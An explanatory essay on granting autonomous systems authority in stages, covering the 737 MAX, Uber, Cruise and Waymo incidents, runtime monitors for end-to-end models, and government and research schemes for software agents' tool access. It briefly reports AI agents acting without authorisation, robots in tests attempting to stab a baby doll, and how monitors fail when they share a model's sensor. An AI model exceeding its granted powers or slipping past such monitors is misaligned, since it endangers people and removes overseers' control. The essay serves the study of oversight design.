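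Perrow separates normal accidents from the far more common kind in which one part fails or someone makes a large, avoidable mistake, so he doesn't count even Chernobyl as one. The airliner and car accidents below probably wouldn't count either, because engineers found fairly simple remedies afterwards.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that it would handle like earlier 737s. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS could act on data from only one, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

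The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, covers the first of two fatal crashes. On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX that had shown speed and altitude faults. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor.

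The aircraft took off again the next morning with 189 people on board. The flight recorders show what happened in the first two and a half minutes:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:20:16 | On the runway, the left and right angle sensors differ by about 21 degrees |
| 23:20:35 | As the nose lifts, the captain's control column starts to shake, which is a stall warning |
| 23:20:44 | The first officer reports that the airspeed readings disagree (164 and 173 knots) |
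| 23:21:12 | He reports that the altitude readings disagree (340 and 570 feet) |
| 23:22:33 | The flaps are fully up. For about ten seconds the stabiliser moves automatically in the nose-down direction, from 6.1 to 3.8 units |
| 23:22:44 | The stabiliser's main electric trim moves it back for five seconds, to 4.7 units |
| 23:22:45 | The aircraft descends at up to 3,570 feet per minute and loses about 600 feet |

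The automatic movement had taken away 2.3 units, and the correction restored only 0.9. If this repeated, the crew would have less control after each cycle. MCAS continued to activate, and about nine minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar sensor error. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

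MCAS could repeatedly move one of the aircraft's most powerful controls, without a pilot's approval, based on a reading from a single small vane sensor. These sensors often malfunctioned, and the FAA had received 216 reports of problems with them, according to Courthouse News.

A simple comparison of the two angle sensors would have revealed the fault before the aircraft left the ground. The aircraft already compared the captain's airspeed and altitude with the first officer's and displayed a warning when they differed, but MCAS didn't compare the angle readings before it moved the stabiliser. The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors. Two sensors aren't enough to identify the faulty one, but the software can leave the stabiliser alone until they agree. That was a reasonable default here, since the previous crew had reached Jakarta safely with the stabiliser's motor off.

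Boeing relied on the pilots to catch any error that got through. It assumed that they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. But in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, Fortune (2020) reports. The KNKT also found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, so the pilots had to diagnose a system they had never heard of while dealing with several other warnings.

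An advisory stage would have made little sense for software whose purpose was to change how the aircraft handled. Shadow mode, in which engineers run a system on live data and record its commands without carrying them out, might have been more useful. Over enough flights, some sensors would have failed, and the records would have shown MCAS commanding the nose down when it shouldn't have. But the records couldn't have shown how pilots would cope with those commands, and Boeing already had a warning about that from the test pilot's experience.

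A rule for withdrawing powers would have given this crew a better chance. The previous crew had in effect taken away MCAS's power to act when they switched off the motor. After landing, they reported some of the faults but not the shaking control column or that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew took off with MCAS's full authority restored. If the airline had required a mechanic to explain the problem before anyone could turn the motor back on, the aircraft might have stayed on the ground.

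### A pedestrian with a changing label

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs what the software did.

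The software labelled each object it detected, for example as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", and then predicted its path from the usual behaviour of that kind of object and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
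| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
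| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alert sounds, and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman, who died at the scene.

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, and her positions over those five seconds would have shown something crossing the road. The planner couldn't use those positions because it depended on a label that kept changing. Uber could have designed the software to keep her positions when the label changed, or to slow the car when the label changed often. After the crash, it made the first change and also had the software allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the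 point of impact.

The design also kept the car from braking hard once the software had detected the danger. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 0.71 g, which slows a car by about 16 mph each second, or braking that built up very suddenly. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. If braking could only make the crash less severe, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

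By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 20 mph instead of 39 if it had begun to brake when the software detected the emergency. This assumes that the brakes took 0.3 seconds to take effect and that the car then slowed at 0.92 g, the rate police calculated for that vehicle and road. Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake prevented such a response.

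The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, but when Uber's software was driving, it switched that system off. Volvo later simulated how the system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also tested the standard car on a track and found that it either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

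That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also blamed Uber for not planning for inattention, which is a well-known effect of supervising a machine that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

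In a sense, Uber was already authorising its software in stages, because it kept a person in the driver's seat. But it let the software drive at 45 mph without letting it brake as hard as the car could, which reversed the usual rule of granting the power to stop before the power to start. A lower speed limit would have been a better first stage. Braking at 0.71 g, a car needs about 95 feet to stop from 45 mph but only about 30 feet from 25 mph, not counting the delay before the brakes take effect. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

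A serious review before promotion might also have caught the problem with labels. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they often met people crossing away from crosswalks. Comparing the software's predictions with where those people went would probably have revealed the flaw. Arizona didn't require such a review because it had no process for approving tests like these.

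### A safety manoeuvre that caused an injury

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises a review by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise had hired, which found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car until then. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped, Smart Cities Dive reports.

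The car then started moving again. Fortune (2024) reports that its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the decision to move to software errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The planner's choice was reasonable for the side impact that the software had registered, since a car hit from the side is often safer out of traffic. But the software passed this uncertain classification to the planner as fact, and the planner had no step for confirming it before the car moved.

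Such a step could have worked without identifying the type of crash. After any collision, the car could have been required to stay still until it had accounted for every person it was tracking just before. It had tracked the woman until the other car hit her, and then it lost her. If a person disappears from view right next to a car that has just hit something, the car should stay where it is until someone can look.

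Test driving would probably not have revealed this fault, because another driver rarely knocks a person into a test car's path. Cruise already had permission to operate without drivers, and that permission covered both stopping after a crash and moving afterwards. Cruise could have separated these powers by letting the car stop on its own but requiring an employee's approval before it moved again. The car would sometimes have blocked a lane for several minutes while it waited, but that is a smaller harm than a serious injury that can't be undone.

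California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the accident. Cruise says one of the department's reasons was that the company didn't disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Fortune reports that documents seen by Bloomberg News show Cruise told some regulators early on only that the car stopped after hitting her. A regulator can't withdraw a power promptly if the company that holds the evidence leaves out the most important part. As a further consequence, Cruise removed many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

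### A power cut and a queue

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, affected up to 130,000 customers, and some Waymo robotaxis froze during rides, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

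Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. During a power cut, 30 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach an employee. The queue would eventually stop growing, but only because so many cars would be stopped waiting for answers that fewer new requests would come in.

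This is closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident than the two crashes involving pedestrians are. Waymo hasn't blamed a broken part in the cars, and it is sensible for a single car to ask for confirmation at an unusual junction, but hundreds of these requests arrived together. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, which may also have weakened the connection between the cars and their helpers. Axios warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire.

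Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted in a comment that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

Waymo had a check between planning and action, but it worked on one car at a time. The company also needed a check on the whole fleet, such as an early order to park once the number of waiting requests reached a limit. Smart Cities Dive reports that as the blackout continued, Waymo did tell its cars to pull over so it could return them to depots in waves.

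California's test miles wouldn't have revealed this, because they measure how individual cars drive. Expanding the fleet gradually might not have either, since a power cut while the fleet was small might not have produced a queue. A drill would have been a better test. Before adding another few hundred cars, the company could send its remote staff hundreds of simulated requests in ten minutes and measure how long the answers take.

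Waymo said afterwards that it was updating its software to give the cars more context about regional power cuts. If the cars then need less help, the failure will have led to more autonomy. That is reasonable when the cars could cross most dark signals safely and the delays came from the check.

According to Perrow, tight coupling favours central control, because someone with a view of the whole system has to respond quickly, but complex interactions favour local control, because people close to a problem understand it best. Staff at Waymo's headquarters could see that the whole city was dark, while each car had the best view of its own junction, so neither central nor local control would have been right for every decision that day.

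### When a check does harm

Adding a check between every two stages wouldn't necessarily prevent such accidents. Uber's one-second hold on the brakes was such a check. The engineers had added it because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. This wasn't an unreasonable fear. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these, but more needless braking could have caused others like them.

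Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because extra safeguards can create problems of their own. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. There was also no way to set which system's commands took priority if both tried to brake. After the crash, Uber addressed both conflicts by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the systems. It also removed the one-second hold and reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph.

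Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and argued that backup systems may do more harm than good.

This is a good argument against adding checks without studying how they will interact, but it applies to some checks more than others. Software can compare two angle sensors almost instantly, and if they disagree, the pilots can fly without MCAS. The one-second hold in Tempe took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the car travelled about 60 feet during it. Asking a person for confirmation takes longer, and works badly when many machines need it at once. Requests could also pile up for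 an employee who approves the actions of hundreds of software agents.

It is also hard to judge from accident reports how much good a check does. Perrow points out that investigators who find two unusual conditions after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Uber's hold may have prevented many needless emergency stops. To judge whether it was worthwhile, the company would have needed to count the needless stops it prevented and the real hazards for which the car braked too late.

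A designer can also reduce the harm a check's delay might cause by choosing what the machine does while it waits. Uber's car mostly kept its speed during the one-second hold. If it had braked gently, at 0.3 g, it would have slowed by more than 6 mph while the software checked the hazard, and a false alarm would have caused little more than a jolt.

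## Can the powers be separated when one model does everything?

The software in Uber's test car labelled each object and predicted its path before choosing a response, so investigators could work out, second by second, how it had classified the woman the car hit in Tempe. But in some newer cars and robots, a single neural network turns camera images directly into movements, which leaves no obvious place to authorise sensing without planning, or planning without action.

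### From a list of objects to a turn of the wheel

In a modular system, engineers divide the work among separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual sequence in a car. Perception software turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a box around it, and other software predicts where they will go. A planner then produces a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point, and a controller converts it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

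One entry in the object list might be a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, walking left at 1.4 metres per second. The trajectory might have the car slow from 12 to 5 metres per second over the next three seconds. A modular factory robot works similarly, with a list of parts, a path for its hand and commands for its motors. Engineers can record, test or block whatever one program passes to the next.

A pure end-to-end model has none of these handovers. Engineers train one network on many examples of driving until it can turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A vision-language-action model does the same for a robot, but also takes an instruction in ordinary words. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid robot controlled by a Google DeepMind model. When someone asks it to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, it walks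 to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin.

### What an approver loses

Suppose a modular robot sorts parts. Its perception software finds the right part 98% of the time, its planner chooses a workable path 99% of the time, and its gripper holds on 97% of the time, so the robot succeeds about 94% of the time. An approver can see that the gripper is the weakest part, and could refuse to let the robot work near people if its perception were too poor. If an end-to-end robot also succeeds 94% of the time, the approver knows only that overall rate.

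Published results for robots are often totals of this kind. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a humanoid running the DeepMind model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It can evidently find a bulb, so the problem is probably in the movement, but the scores can't confirm that. A robot with different hands picked up objects from a shelf in 76% of attempts and from the floor in 46%. The lower score may be because it saw the objects on the floor poorly or crouched poorly.

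A total also counts harmless and dangerous failures together. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid with a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, placed metal brackets in trays at two car factories with 96% success. This is the company's own figure from a pilot. At 1,000 brackets a shift, that rate would mean 40 failures, and the total doesn't show whether any endangered a worker.

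The approver also has no plan to inspect. Engineers can still run an end-to-end car in shadow mode and compare its steering with a human driver's, but they can't tell from a wrong command whether the network missed a pedestrian or detected her and misjudged her path. An advisory stage is even less practical, because nobody could read and approve a stream of commands for all 22 movements of one of the humanoid's hands.

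An owner who can't separate a model's sensing, planning and acting can still limit its authority by disconnecting the robot's motors, capping their speed or fencing off its work area. However, these limits apply to everything the model does, so they don't let the owner trust its perception without also trusting its planning.

### Why developers join the stages

In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made the company's case for end-to-end driving in a post on X, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). The blog qwagrox quotes him as calling the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". He also argued that a network can learn human values from data more easily than engineers can write them down.

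One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is an animal on the road that may or may not be about to cross. If the object list records only "animal, 15 metres ahead, stationary", the planner has no information that the animal was crouching to run. Uber's software similarly lost information when it discarded the woman's earlier positions. Engineers can add posture to the list, but they would have to anticipate every useful detail.

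Modules are also hard to maintain. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls building and maintaining the connections between them a significant drawback. Even Waymo, which opposes pure end-to-end driving, complains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) of "modular spaghetti" from when separate programs detected pedestrians and traffic lights. It now prefers a few large models.

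Wayve, a British company, argues that a single network adapts more easily to new places. In a funding announcement, Wayve (2026) claims to have driven in more than 500 cities in one year without first training its software on them. However, driving in a city is easier than driving there unsupervised. London's transport authority licensed 15 Wayve cars for Uber's robotaxi service in August 2026, but the cars were to have safety drivers at first, according to the OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026).

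Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The company had experimented with EMMA, a model that turned camera images directly into driving plans. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, EMMA was good at complicated scenes but poor at judging space, and it needed a lot of computing power.

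Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo's safety record doesn't show whether its software is safer than Tesla's, because the two companies' cars also differ in their sensors and maps. A fair comparison would run both kinds of software in the same car on the same roads.

For *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team tested a vision-language-action model on long tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, with and without a feature that makes it write short steps before moving. The robots made considerably more progress with the written steps. According to the team, this is because turning an instruction into steps, and then steps into movements, is easier than doing both at once. So an intermediate stage can lose information but can also improve performance, at least when the model can write freely instead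 of following a format set by engineers.

### Outputs that people can read

Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" can describe how engineers train a network without describing its structure. This kind of training passes corrections for each error back through the whole network, so the early parts learn to produce output that the later parts can use. A network trained this way can still have distinct parts. Understanding AI argues that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve are therefore more alike than their marketing suggests.

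Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with three parts. The first combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to locate objects quickly. The second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to generate a trajectory for the car.

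These parts mostly pass each other "embeddings", long lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself. People can't read embeddings, so the model also outputs objects and a description of the road in a form they can read. Engineers can compare these outputs with a scene whose contents they know, so the approver again has a perception error rate.

That error rate applies only to the object list, and the trajectory may depend on other information in the embeddings. The list could correctly include a cyclist while the car plans to drive into her. An approver should therefore ask how often the trajectory conflicts with the list, as well as how often the list is wrong.

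Kenny and colleagues (2024) try to close this gap with a Concept-Wrapper Network, which ties a driving model's decisions to concepts people can understand. They tested it on a real self-driving car and claim it did not make the driving worse. Motional, a self-driving company that developed it with MIT researchers, has a commercial interest in the result.

DeepMind uses separate models to plan a robot's task and to control its movements. If the robot is asked to pack a suitcase for London, one model checks the itinerary and weather forecast and produces instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". It passes each instruction to a vision-language-action model, which breaks it into movements lasting a few seconds and may also write out those movements ("close the gripper").

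An owner could approve the packing list or allow only certain instructions, similar to restricting a software agent's tools. The model writes out its movements too fast for anyone to approve them, but engineers can read them afterwards to diagnose a failure. The engineers should also compare the text with video, because a model that writes "close the gripper" might still knock over a lamp.

### A monitor outside the model

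Runtime assurance doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to neural networks. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. A simpler, safe controller serves as a backup, and a monitor controls when to switch to it.

According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the backup in Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

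Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, treat even the backup as a black box. Their method checks the controllers' behaviour while the machine runs, so engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

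To see how a monitor works, suppose an end-to-end robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a shelf and can brake at 4 m/s². If the monitor and brakes take 0.1 seconds to react, the robot needs this much room:

takeover distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres

The monitor repeatedly measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. When the distance falls to 0.7 metres, the monitor cuts off the model's commands and brakes. If it braked at 0.5 metres instead, the robot would travel 0.2 metres before the brakes took effect, and it would hit the shelf at about 1.3 m/s.

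The right distance depends on conditions that the monitor must either measure or assume:

| Situation | Before braking starts | While braking | Person's movement | Take over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot above | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | – | 0.7 m |
| Half the speed (1 m/s) | 0.1 m | 0.125 m | – | 0.225 m |
| A slippery floor halves the braking | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | – | 1.2 m |
| Reaction takes 0.5 seconds | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | – | 1.5 m |
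| A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.96 m | 1.66 m |

Halving the speed cuts the distance by about two-thirds. The slow-reaction row shows why the monitor should run on the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to its commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. A monitor on those servers would have the same delay.

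As long as the distance reading and the assumed braking performance are right, the monitor protects the shelf whatever the model gets wrong, whether it misreads the instruction, sees a clear path where there is none or obeys someone who tricked it. An approver can test the monitor and brakes thoroughly without knowing why the model makes mistakes.

The rule protects only against the danger it describes. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports tests by Robocurve in which robots tried to stab a doll that looked like a baby and put a can of flammable material on a hotplate. A stopping-distance rule wouldn't keep the can off the hotplate. It could prevent the stabbing by keeping the robot away from everything, but then the robot couldn't slice bread. To let the robot touch bread but not a baby, the monitor has to tell them apart,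 which requires the kind of perception that is hard to verify.

Developers therefore also use AI to check a model's plans. Waymo has a separate AI-based layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks unsafe ones. This layer can handle more situations than a distance rule can, but it is harder to prove correct. It also needs a trajectory to check, so it couldn't check a model that produced only steering commands.

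Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that a similar feature in an earlier version was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company reports that checking the robot's reasoning as it moves increased safe task completion by 43% when people were nearby. That could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%, and an approver would treat those very differently.

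### When the monitor uses the same sensor

Suppose the monitor gets its distances from the same sensor as the model, and the sensor overstates them by 0.4 metres. The monitor takes over when the reading is 0.7 metres, but the shelf is really 0.3 metres away. The robot travels 0.2 metres before the brakes take effect, brakes for the last 0.1 metres and hits the shelf at about 1.8 m/s. With an error of 0.5 metres or more, the robot hits the shelf before the brakes take effect. The model won't slow the robot down either, because the same reading shows a clear path.

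Two sensors of the same kind could fail together, for instance in dust or bright sunlight, like the water works' two probes on one clogged pipe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. Suppose each of two sensors misses an obstacle once in 1,000 approaches. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle about once in a million approaches. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds both, they miss it together about once in 10,000 approaches, or 100 times as often.

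Waymo's combination of cameras, radar and lidar makes it easier to give a monitor different sensors from the driving model. In a car that relies only on cameras, as in Tesla's approach, the monitor would also have to use cameras, so fog or glare could affect both. The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack sensor, but it didn't help while MCAS used data from only one.

Engineers can also monitor the inputs. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, 2023) describes a safety architecture with one monitor for the incoming data and another for the controller. The input monitor could stop the robot when its camera image became too blurred to trust, even if the model's output still showed a clear path.

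In Robocurve's tests, the robots exceeded the accepted level of risk 27% of the time with normal images and 88% of the time with blurred ones. Before letting a robot work near people, an owner could blur its camera images the same way, put a padded dummy in its path and see whether the monitor still stops the robot.

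## What steps have been proposed for software agents?

A language model, like an end-to-end robot, senses, analyzes and plans in one network. But a software agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, and its owner can grant or refuse each tool separately. Security agencies and researchers have proposed several ways to decide which tools an agent should get first and when it may use them without approval.

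### Official advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies published their joint guide to AI agents on May 1, 2026. They recommend that an organisation start an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and then increase its access and autonomy in phases. The organisation should keep evaluating the agent and use the results to expand its role or, after failures, to take back access and autonomy. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should restrict its permissions automatically.

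In the guide, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for such work from moving on to riskier activities by itself. Under this advice, an agent that handles low-risk tasks well can be given more of them, or more freedom in doing them, but not a high-risk job. The guide does not define numbered levels or set a standard that an agent must meet before moving to the next phase.

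The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors come closest to separating an agent's powers. They suggest dividing work among agents with fixed roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads customers' emails can't issue refunds. They also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same language model, because they can all make the same mistake, just as two chlorine probes on one clogged pipe can both give a wrong reading.

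They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. For example, a company that pays the same rent every month can set up a standing order instead of using an agent.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, issued its own interim advice on August 20, 2026. It did so after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes the three degrees of human involvement in the advice:

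- With a human "in the loop", a person approves actions before they happen.
- With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the agent and can intervene.
- With a human "out of the loop", the agent works without human review.

For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight, a named person or group responsible for the agent, and technical limits as well as written instructions. The technical limits matter partly because an agent may lose track of its instructions when it compresses its record of a long task.

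The NCSC also has a four-level scale for how tightly an organisation restricts an agent's network access. At the lowest level, the agent can connect to anything. At the highest, it has no outside connection and uses a locally hosted model. These restrictions also limit which powers the agent can have. At the highest level, an agent could read stored invoices and recommend payments, but it couldn't connect to the bank to make them.

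Another suggestion is to run agents only during office hours at first, and at night or on weekends once the controls have proved effective. This ensures that someone is there to notice a problem and stop the agent, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model. It does not change what the agent may do or which actions need approval.

In September 2026 the NCSC published further advice, this time on using agents to defend computer networks. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the advice includes a way to estimate how risky each defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest first. The safest actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that more research is needed on how to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk.

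Official work elsewhere has been more general. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a model governance framework for agents in 2026, which *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes as high-level. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for views on the security of agents and published an analysis in May. Respondents broadly agreed that agents create new kinds of threat, according to *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece in FedScoop by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky. He wants US agencies to adopt a three-level scale. Every agent would come with a statement of its credentials, the networks it can reach and the actions it can take without approval.

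None of this advice is binding. The joint guide carries a disclaimer that its material is general and isn't legal advice, and the NCSC plans to replace its August advice with formal guidance. Some laws do apply to agents, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But according to *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, neither the Act nor the main voluntary standards provide a single working model for increasing an agent's autonomy.

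### What changes at each level?

Researchers have been more willing to define levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its example is an agent that helps someone research the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant provides preferences and expert knowledge when asked, while the agent plans and does the work. The consultant can comment or pause the agent, but may have no way to take over.

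Planning therefore passes from the person to the agent over the first three levels, although the tools stay the same. The levels don't show whether an agent should have a given tool, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate matter called agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent with an approver may not have a person checking its work.

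*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) proposes levels of authority that run from observing (A0) to delegating authority to other agents (A4). The owner sets a maximum level, and the agent's authority rises or falls within that limit as the evidence supporting it changes. For example, a trading agent tested in calm markets might lose its right to trade on its own during a crash, even though the agent itself has not changed.

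ACCA also allows for grants that can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one agent may pay any existing supplier up to $500, while another may pay a single supplier up to $5,000. Neither has more authority than the other, so putting them on different levels would be misleading.

Weber and Taneja assign a level to each skill, so the same agent might send routine letters alone but only observe negotiations. The agent first watches a professional at work, then writes drafts that can't take effect, then writes drafts that take effect if a person endorses them, and finally works alone. They point out that even watching needs a lawful basis, because recording a coaching session or a medical conversation affects the people in it.

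Three other schemes are useful for comparison. *AI-GRACE* (2026) is a framework for organisations that deploy agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines levels by the rights an agent exercises without a person involved. *Soei* (2026) covers agents that write software.

| Scheme | What changes from level to level | Who or what authorises the change | Are sensing, planning and action separate? |
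|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user goes from operating the agent to observing it | The developer chooses; an outside body could certify the level | No, it grades the user's involvement |
| ACCA | The agent goes from observing to delegating authority | Current evidence and policy, up to the owner's ceiling | Partly; observing comes first, and permissions and limits can vary separately |
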